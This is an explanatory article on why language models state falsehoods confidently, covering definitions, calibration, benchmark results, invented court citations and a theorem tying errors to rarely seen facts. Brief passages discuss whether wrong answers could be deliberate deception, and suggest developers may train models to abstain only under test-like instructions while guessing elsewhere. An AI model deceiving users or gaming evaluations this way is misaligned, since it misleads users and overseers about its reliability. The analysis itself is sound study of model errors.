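# Why Language Models State Falsehoods with Confidence, and Whether Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps

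## What is a hallucination, and how does a language model come to produce one?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating, one fragment at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They are seldom wrong about facts that appear in many texts, but they also produce fluent, specific statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations.

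In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They requested a day and month only "if you know". Three attempts produced three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. None of the attempts produced "I don't know", although the instruction allowed it.

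### How a model writes an answer

Before a language model processes text, a separate step cuts it into tokens, which are common fragments such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, may reach a model as four tokens: D, EEP, SEE and K. The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

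Each token is usually drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. If most of the probability is on one date, as it would be for Einstein's birthday, repeated attempts usually return that date. If it is spread thinly over dozens of dates, each attempt is likely to return a different one, which is what the replies about Kalai look like.

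The model learns these probabilities in training. In pretraining, the first stage, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output, also called weights) to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. Formally, the procedure minimises the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a passage x from that text. This penalty is zero when p(x) is 1 and grows without limit as p(x) approaches 0. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

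Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text like autocomplete. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a model may spell perfectly and still make up a date to finish the sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…". Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, describes its two usual components: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which training rewards selected behaviour. The reward may reflect human preferences or the result of a program that checks answers. Post-training changes the model's parameters and therefore the probabilities of its possible replies.

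The model does not look up facts at any point in this process. A database with no entry for Kalai's birthday returns an empty field, but a language model always assigns the possible next tokens probabilities that add up to one. It therefore produces some date unless training has moved enough of that probability onto a phrase like "I don't know". Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can recall from its weights. This knowledge consists of tendencies to continue a text in one way rather than another, and it is weakest for facts that the training text rarely mentions.

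Many products now add retrieval, in which a search program finds documents and places their text in the model's input. The model still writes its answer token by token, and the answer can depart from the documents.

### False about the world, or unsupported by a source

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which fits the birthday case. Older research on automatic summaries and translations used the word for text that was unfaithful to a source. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish factuality, which is whether a claim is correct, from source faithfulness, which is whether the supplied evidence supports it.

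A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that the source it was told to use does not support. This broad definition covers two kinds of failure. Suppose someone asks a model to summarize a company's annual report using only that report. If the summary correctly gives the chief executive's year of birth, but the report never mentions it, the statement is true but unsupported. If the report contains a wrong sales figure and the summary repeats it, the statement is false even though it matches the source.

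The two checks also differ in what a missing source proves. If the report doesn't support a claim in the summary, that is enough to count the claim as a hallucination. For an open question about the world, Yu and colleagues note that failing to find a source leaves the claim unknown rather than showing it is false.

Researchers also distinguish "intrinsic" from "extrinsic" hallucinations, but they define "extrinsic" in different ways. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3" in ten trials, even though the word was in the prompt. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier convention, in which an extrinsic hallucination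 adds information that may well be true but that nobody can verify from the source.

Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer that comes with a warning is a hallucination. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts replies into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer. A hallucination rate counts the errors, either as a share of all questions or as a share of those the model did not answer correctly. Kim and colleagues would apply a stricter definition that excludes a wrong answer beginning "I am not sure but maybe", because the hedge gives the reader a reason to check.

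Researchers rarely apply that rule, though most seem to accept it. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that the field should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey is small, but the audit alone is reason to check which errors a published hallucination rate includes before comparing it with another.

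### Why a false statement is not yet a lie

On the traditional philosophical account, a speaker lies only if they believe a statement is false and intend the listener to believe it. A language model giving a wrong birthday is not evidence of either. Yu and colleagues use a similar standard for language models in their survey. They require evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation before they call an answer deceptive, and an answer can be false, persistent and self-contradictory without any such evidence.

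The evidence would have to come from further tests, and Yu and colleagues name two sorts. The first is to reword the question to see whether the model has access to the information. If other wordings reliably produced Kalai's true birthday, ignorance would not explain the three wrong dates. The second is to change what the model stands to gain from a false answer and see whether its answer changes. If the model gave the right date whenever it had nothing to gain from a wrong one, deception would be a serious possibility. The DeepSeek case includes no such test, and a model trying to mislead someone would be unlikely to give three inconsistent dates.

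### The dispute over the name

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect, which doctors observe in dementia and after some brain injuries. They concede that fewer people understand the word. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term is more considerate of people with mental health disorders and signals a lack of malicious intent.

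The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted the term "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names for confabulation, and reports that some commenters objected to both words because they attribute human characteristics to machines. The objection seems to apply just as well to "confabulation", which also comes from medicine. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that human and machine confabulation are alike in observable behaviour, such as filling gaps and keeping a story coherent. The mechanisms are fundamentally different, since a language model has no episodic memory that could fail.

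Sources also disagree on what the new word covers. NIST applies it to all confidently presented false content, and to output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts earlier output. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly under identical instructions.

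Kim and colleagues nearly reverse this scheme. They call an error a confabulation if it survives every rewording, instruction and sampling setting that the experimenter tries, and the model never expresses uncertainty. If any of these brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a well-known trick question, "how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", to which people answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. A wrong answer about sotorasib would therefore be a confabulation in the earlier scheme but a semantic illusion in theirs.

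In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for a more radical term, "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to misrepresent it, but Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care what is true, like a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Frankfurt's remark that "bullshit need not be false".

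Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that lying and hallucinating both require some concern with truth, which language models lack because their designers built them to produce convincing text. They call the models' output "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead. They also suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may produce "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. That stronger claim depends on whether a model can have intentions.

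Other philosophers have disputed the argument. It describes pretraining fairly well, because the training formula contains no term for truth. It describes post-training less well, because developers reward correct answers there, though whether such a reward amounts to "concern" is debatable. The label also applies to a model's true statements as much as to its false ones, because the same process generates both. Anyone who wants to count the false ones therefore needs another term, and the usual one is still "hallucination."

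### Three things called confidence

People often call hallucinations "confident", a word that can mean three things. One is the probability the model gave to the words it produced, which chatbot users do not normally see. Another is stated confidence, the figure or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The third is the assured tone of the prose. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, Claude replied that it "most commonly stands for Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", with no hint of doubt in the phrasing even though the initials do not match.

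The probability a model assigns to an answer, the tone of the answer and the confidence the model states can differ widely. Suppose a model has no information about a woman's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, giving each about 0.27%. Sampling happens to select 15 June, and the model replies "Her birthday is 15 June" in the tone of an encyclopaedia. When the user asks how sure it is, it writes "95%". That figure is generated text, like the date, and nothing in the process forces it to match the 0.27%.

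The DeepSeek replies share some of these features. All three were dates given without a hedge, and all three dates were different, which suggests that no single date held most of the probability. If one date had held 90% of the probability, three independent attempts would have produced three different dates less than 3% of the time.

The probability a model assigns to a particular wording is an imperfect guide even to what the model has learned. A model may split its probability between "15 June", "June 15" and "the middle of June", so each phrase looks unlikely even though all three express the same fact. The birthday prompt avoided this problem by specifying a format.

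A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A model can be calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case. The model that spreads its confidence evenly over 365 dates is perfectly calibrated, but if it always answers, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

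It also matters which kind of confidence is being tested. Yu and colleagues apply the term to the confidence a model states, while Kalai and colleagues apply it to the probabilities the model assigns. An assured tone cannot be checked in either way because it provides no number. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities matched accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning.

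### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Before answering, a model can write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps. These steps become part of the text, so they influence every token that follows. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the name, went through the letters one by one and counted one D.

A model can be made to write such steps in two ways. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes an instruction such as "think step by step" or worked examples, and the model's parameters stay the same. A reasoning model, such as R1, has had additional training, usually reinforcement learning, that makes it write a long chain of thought before it answers. Some providers show users the whole chain, while others show a summary or nothing. Even a visible chain is generated text, and Yu and colleagues warn that it may not be a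 transcript of the computation behind the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer, and a chain of thought can be sensible throughout without being faithful.

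## How often do current models state falsehoods with confidence?

Published hallucination rates for recent language models range from about 1% to more than 90%. Some models hallucinate more than others, but much of the spread comes from how researchers calculate the rate, especially which total they divide the number of errors by.

### One set of answers, several error rates

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and declines to answer 10. Model B gets 40 right and 6 wrong, and declines to answer 54.

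| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 40% |
| Net score | right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 10 | 34 |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 6% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 44% | 13% |

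Model A is more accurate than Model B but does worse on every other measure. It gives 10 more right answers and 34 more wrong ones, which is better overall only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, but not for a nurse checking a dose.

Model A's hallucination rate of 80% means that it gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, to 40 of the 50 questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 80% of its answers were false. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although it would mislead its user on only 5% of questions. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly, which for model A is 80% of 50%, or 40%.

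### Short questions without search

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many leading laboratories to make sure the set was hard. The results therefore describe questions that only an expert could answer, and ordinary users probably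 see a lower error rate.

The model has no search tool or documents. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grader counts that as an abstention.

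The grader uses that last category only when the reply contains no answer, so a wrong figure with a warning attached seems to count as a hallucination, though the stricter definition from Kim and colleagues would exclude it. The test doesn't measure how confident a wrong answer sounds, although the instruction to answer only if confident gives the model a clear reason not to guess.

If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the two less familiar measures are:

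- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score 0. That would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at the launch in November 2025, because only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero.

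The newer edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new set for that reason alone. The table below shows results from both editions, with reasoning settings in brackets. The figures marked ≈ and the upper limits come from applying the two formulas to the published figures.

| Model | Edition | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers among all questions |
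|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | ≈ −10 | ≈ 49% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | ≈ 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | ≈ 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 26% | ≈ −6 | ≈ 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | ≈ 69% | 46 | ≈ 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | ≈ 59% | 11% | 54 | ≈ 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | v1.1 | under 50% | 4% | 46 or less | under 5% |

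On v1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, but it still answered about 22 in 100 questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer right but only about 5 in 100 wrong, which gave it the highest net score. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 fell between theirs. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku was a more extreme case. When it launched in 2025, it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, but it gave more wrong answers than right ones because its factual knowledge was so limited.

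The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in under a year. The two scores come from different question sets, so the exact size of the gain means little. But removing easy questions tends to lower scores, so it can't explain the rise. Memorised questions don't seem to explain it either, because across 86 models the average net score on the questions Artificial Analysis publishes differed by only 0.2 points from the average on those it keeps private. Developers may still have trained their models to decline under instructions like the test's, and such models could guess more freely without being told to abstain.

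News coverage of these figures can be unreliable. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon hallucinated "at 4.2% on factual questions". Artificial Analysis gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, so Voss probably attributed Argon's figure to Carbon. The wording also suggests a share of all questions, but the benchmark's rate is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly.

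### Longer answers with sources

People often ask chatbots for explanations rather than single facts, and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of use with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, another language model uses the conversation to write a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim.

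For the first three fields, an automated judge splits the replies into individual claims and checks a sample of them. It searches the web and reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs when it can get them, to check whether each source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited a paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but stated that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

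Because programming answers rarely cite sources, the judge checks them for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist. If a reply contains even one, the whole reply counts as a hallucination.

For legal claims, the judge must fail a citation if any detail, such as the year, is wrong, and must fail a claim that the source supports only in part. Some of the "hallucinations" are therefore small errors in mostly accurate statements. To check the judge, two postgraduates reviewed more than 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. The judge agreed with their consensus 97% of the time on whether the source was real and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. This agreement is high enough to show large differences between models but not small ones.

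Fan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering, each with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of claims, or of whole replies for programming, that the judge counted as hallucinations.

| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
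| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases. Both models date from late 2025, and their successors may do better.

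### What search fixes

Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. Without search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims had a false or incorrect reference, compared with 7.0% with search. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the share fell from 28.1% to 6.4%.

Search was less effective at making claims match their sources. With search, the share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. These shares include claims whose reference was itself false. Subtracting those leaves claims that cited a real source correctly but misreported what it said. They fell from about 45% to 23% of all claims for Opus, but only from about 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

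A citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, because the reader has to read the paper rather than just search for its title.

The models may have made these errors because they had not read the papers. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links in their search results. They also found that Claude cited encyclopaedic sources much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. Opus may therefore have had a lower error rate partly because it chose sources that are easier to read and summarise.

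### More reasoning and more turns

Reasoning before answering helped some models. In the legal field, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off and 28.8% with it set to low. The rate then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 76.8% across the four fields, compared with 75.8% for the version that answers directly.

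Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason more have more chances to be wrong because they write longer, more detailed answers. In the legal field, Opus cited 734 different sources at its low reasoning setting and 1,073 at its high one. Its error rate hardly changed, so the longer answers would contain more false claims in total.

Error rates also rose over the three turns in the legal, research and medical conversations. The researchers argue that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation it reads before each reply. As evidence, they measured the share of false references from the first turn that reappeared later in the research conversations. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which repeated 34 of 166.

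For most of the models, such repetition seems too rare to explain the rise by itself. Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of its 256 false references. An early mistake could mislead a model in other ways, but the follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure details. In programming, the trend was the opposite, which Fan and colleagues attribute to conversations that moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

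A smaller experiment in the same study used 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and others about things that do not exist, such as a mountain called "Mount Everbriar". In art and research, where the two kinds could be compared directly, models were more likely to hallucinate about obscure items and to decline questions about invented ones. The researchers' explanation is that the training text contains enough about an obscure item for a model to guess, but too little for it to guess correctly. If so, users have most reason to be careful with questions about real things that few people have written about.

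### Why one test gives 4% and another more than 50%

Newer models explain only part of the gap between Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience and the rates above 50% on HalluHard, because a single model can have very different rates on the two tests. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% on AA-Omniscience in 2025, the lowest of any model, but 79.5% on HalluHard. GPT-5 with reasoning did much worse than Haiku on AA-Omniscience, at 81%, but better on HalluHard, at 64.8%.

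Haiku did well on AA-Omniscience by declining to answer. The instructions there invite a model to abstain, and each abstention lowers its error rate by adding to the total that errors are divided by. HalluHard asks for a full explanation with citations and measures errors only as a share of the claims the model makes, so admitting ignorance doesn't lower the rate.

The tests also require different amounts of detail. An answer to an AA-Omniscience question is a single name, date or number. A HalluHard claim must state a correct fact and cite a real source that supports it. HalluHard judges each programming reply as a whole, which raises the hallucination rate further. If each reply contained 20 function calls, and each call had an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 64% of replies would contain at least one invented call.

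Topic matters at least as much. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that the GPT-5 family, without web access, had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects. On their own research questions, half of which came from papers with 30 citations or fewer, the full-size GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated at a rate of 91.1%. Short questions with an undisputed answer are also easy for a model that can search. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. Rates are also low when models summarise a supplied document. Voss quotes figures between 3.3% and 7% for three models from a leaderboard that the company Vectara updated in July 2026.

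### Invented cases in court

When nobody checks a model's answers, its falsehoods can end up in court filings. According to Voss, a public tracker, which the article does not name, had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

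We can't calculate an error rate from this count, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI during the same period. The count could rise eightfold even while the models improved, if many more lawyers used them or if judges and opponents checked citations more carefully. It also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. But it shows that fabricated references are convincing enough to get past trained professionals who had the means and a strong reason to check them.

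## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

Models copy some falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce falsehoods even if all of that text were true. Their proof depends only on the aim of pretraining, which is to learn the probabilities of a body of text from a limited sample. It therefore applies even to models that aren't neural networks or don't write one token at a time.

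A model could avoid all falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training sentences word for word, but it would not match the way language is used. A model that matched real usage perfectly would also make no errors, but training it would take an impractical amount of text. The proof concerns the models that developers build, which match the text closely but not perfectly.

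### Using a text generator to sort true from false

In a task Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", we are given an equal mix of true statements from the training text and plausible false ones, and we label each statement valid or invalid. We can use any base model for this, because a base model assigns a probability to every statement. We label a statement valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, and invalid otherwise.

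The theorem links the mistakes in this sorting task to the falsehoods the model writes. It uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of errors, meaning plausible falsehoods. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p(x) is the probability of statement x in the training text, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it. Since the text is all true, p(x) is zero for every error.
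- err is the total probability the model gives to errors, or the share of its output that is false.
- err_iiv is the model's misclassification rate in the sorting task, with the cut-off at 1/|E|.
- T is the set of statements the model places above the cut-off, and δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|. This is the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of the training text that does.

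The result is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people appear equally often in the kind of text a model is meant to match. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned 600 of the birthdays and, for each of the other 400 people, spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, far above the cut-off of 1/364,000. Each statement about the other 400 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cut-off.

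The model therefore labels 400 of the 1,000 true statements invalid and labels all the false ones correctly. True statements make up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.2. The learned birthdays account for 60% of both the text and the output, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.4 − 1/364, or 39.7%. The model's actual error rate is 39.9%, because its guesses about the 400 people are right one time in 365.

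The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. A false statement above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Each such sorting mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as it does to the error rate on the sorting test.

Below the cut-off, the sorting mistakes are true statements that the model labels invalid. The model gives each one a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. But if δ is small, the model must put about as much probability below the cut-off as the training text does. That is more than the true statements there can receive, so the rest goes to false ones.

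### Why pretraining keeps δ small

δ measures a weak form of calibration. Suppose the statements in T make up 60% of the training text but 70% of the model's output. Scaling down the probability of everything in T by the same factor, and scaling up the rest, would lower the penalty that pretraining minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the penalty as that factor changes. If δ isn't zero, training can still improve the model by making this adjustment, provided the model is flexible enough to make it.

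The theorem shows that a model with a small δ must write falsehoods at a rate set by how badly it separates true statements from false ones. This doesn't mean that good models hallucinate because they are good, since a small δ, like calibration in general, doesn't require much knowledge.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can recognise a misspelling it has never seen before because the rules of spelling recur throughout its training text. Birthdays follow no such rules, and Kalai and colleagues call facts like these "arbitrary facts". Their correct answers are random and independent of one another, so learning one doesn't help a model predict another.

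How often a base model errs on these facts depends on how many are missing from its training text. We can't count the missing ones directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she caught only once. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is because if we pick one of the 100 at random and treat it as the next catch, there is a 20% chance that its species is absent from the other 99.

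The equivalent for a language model is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training examples divided by the total number of examples. If the rate for birthdays is 20%, roughly 20% of birthday statements in further text of the same kind would concern people whose birthdays don't appear in the training examples. A calibrated model states birthdays for such people about as often as the text does, but it can only guess the dates.

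Singletons indicate how much else is missing from the training data, but they need not be the facts the model gets wrong. It may have memorised every one of them. The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. If 80 out of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each concern a different person, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people are singletons.

The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues relies on the fact that the trained model can't depend on birthdays that were absent from its training text. We can therefore treat those birthdays as if they were picked at random after training finished, so no training method can do better than chance at telling which dates are correct.

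### The bound in numbers

For arbitrary facts, the theorem becomes (Theorem 2 in the preprint, Theorem 3 in *Nature*):

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. The inequality uses the question with the fewest wrong answers. The 2 appears because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample, and the inequality holds with at least 99% probability.

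With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates for each person, the bound depends heavily on N:

| Training examples | Term for valid replies | Term for sampling | Lower bound before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | below zero |

With 100 million examples, a base model must err on at least about 18% of birthday questions, minus δ. With one million, this lower bound falls to about 8%, and below roughly 330,000 it disappears. The bound weakens because small samples are a poor guide to what is missing, not because models trained on less text hallucinate less.

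For large samples, the bound is nearly as high as it could be. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that memorises every answer in the training examples and guesses at random among the possible answers to all other questions. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

That method also produces "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does, but it still makes false statements. Writers say they don't know something when they lack the information themselves, so their admissions don't indicate gaps in the model's training. Adding more of these admissions to the text would make a calibrated model abstain more often, but not specifically on the questions it can't answer.

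### Errors that missing facts don't explain

Country capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is practically zero. The bound then gives no information, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Models are notorious for producing them, yet Kalai and colleagues expect references to have a low singleton rate too, because publications tend to appear in several places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists.

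This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but it means that singletons can't be the main explanation for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are less reliable than a database at storing titles. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

The general theorem still applies when the errors come from the limits of a type of model. Let opt(G) be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that type could achieve in the sorting task. If each question has one right answer out of C choices and the model can't abstain, its rate of wrong answers is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G).

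Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, are an example. They predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of…" or "He lost it and was completely out of…", a trigram model predicts from "out of" alone, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Its lowest possible misclassification rate is one half. With two choices, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ × ½, or 50%, no matter how much text the model trains on.

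Letter counting is a more recent example of a similar problem. Anyone who can spell DEEPSEEK can work out how many Ds it has, so the number isn't an arbitrary fact. But models read text as tokens, which are a poor format for counting letters. DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds correctly, while DeepSeek-V3 did not. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that V3's failure came from the model rather than from missing data, assuming that the two had similar training text.

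Some answers are also too hard to compute. No ordinary computer can reliably decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so a model that always offers a decryption will usually be wrong.

Real training text also contains errors, including conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions, and base models reproduce them. The theorem assumes there are no such errors and shows that models would still produce falsehoods. Post-training removes some of the common misconceptions.

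Unusual prompts also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" This question may be rare in training text, and some models get it wrong, perhaps because of the association between lead and weight.

### Testing the link on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of the singleton bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each fact was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own.

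As the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%, the bigram models' hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%. The bigram models hallucinated less than that because they became less calibrated as the share of these facts grew, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from its lower bound on the hallucination rate.

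This experiment shows a clear link between singletons and falsehoods, but the cause is less clear. A bigram model picks the genre based only on the director, so it can easily give one film the genre of another by the same person. That error comes from the model's limited context, as with a trigram model, rather than from a missing fact. Also, in a sample of fixed size, more repetition means fewer different facts to learn, which could reduce errors by itself.

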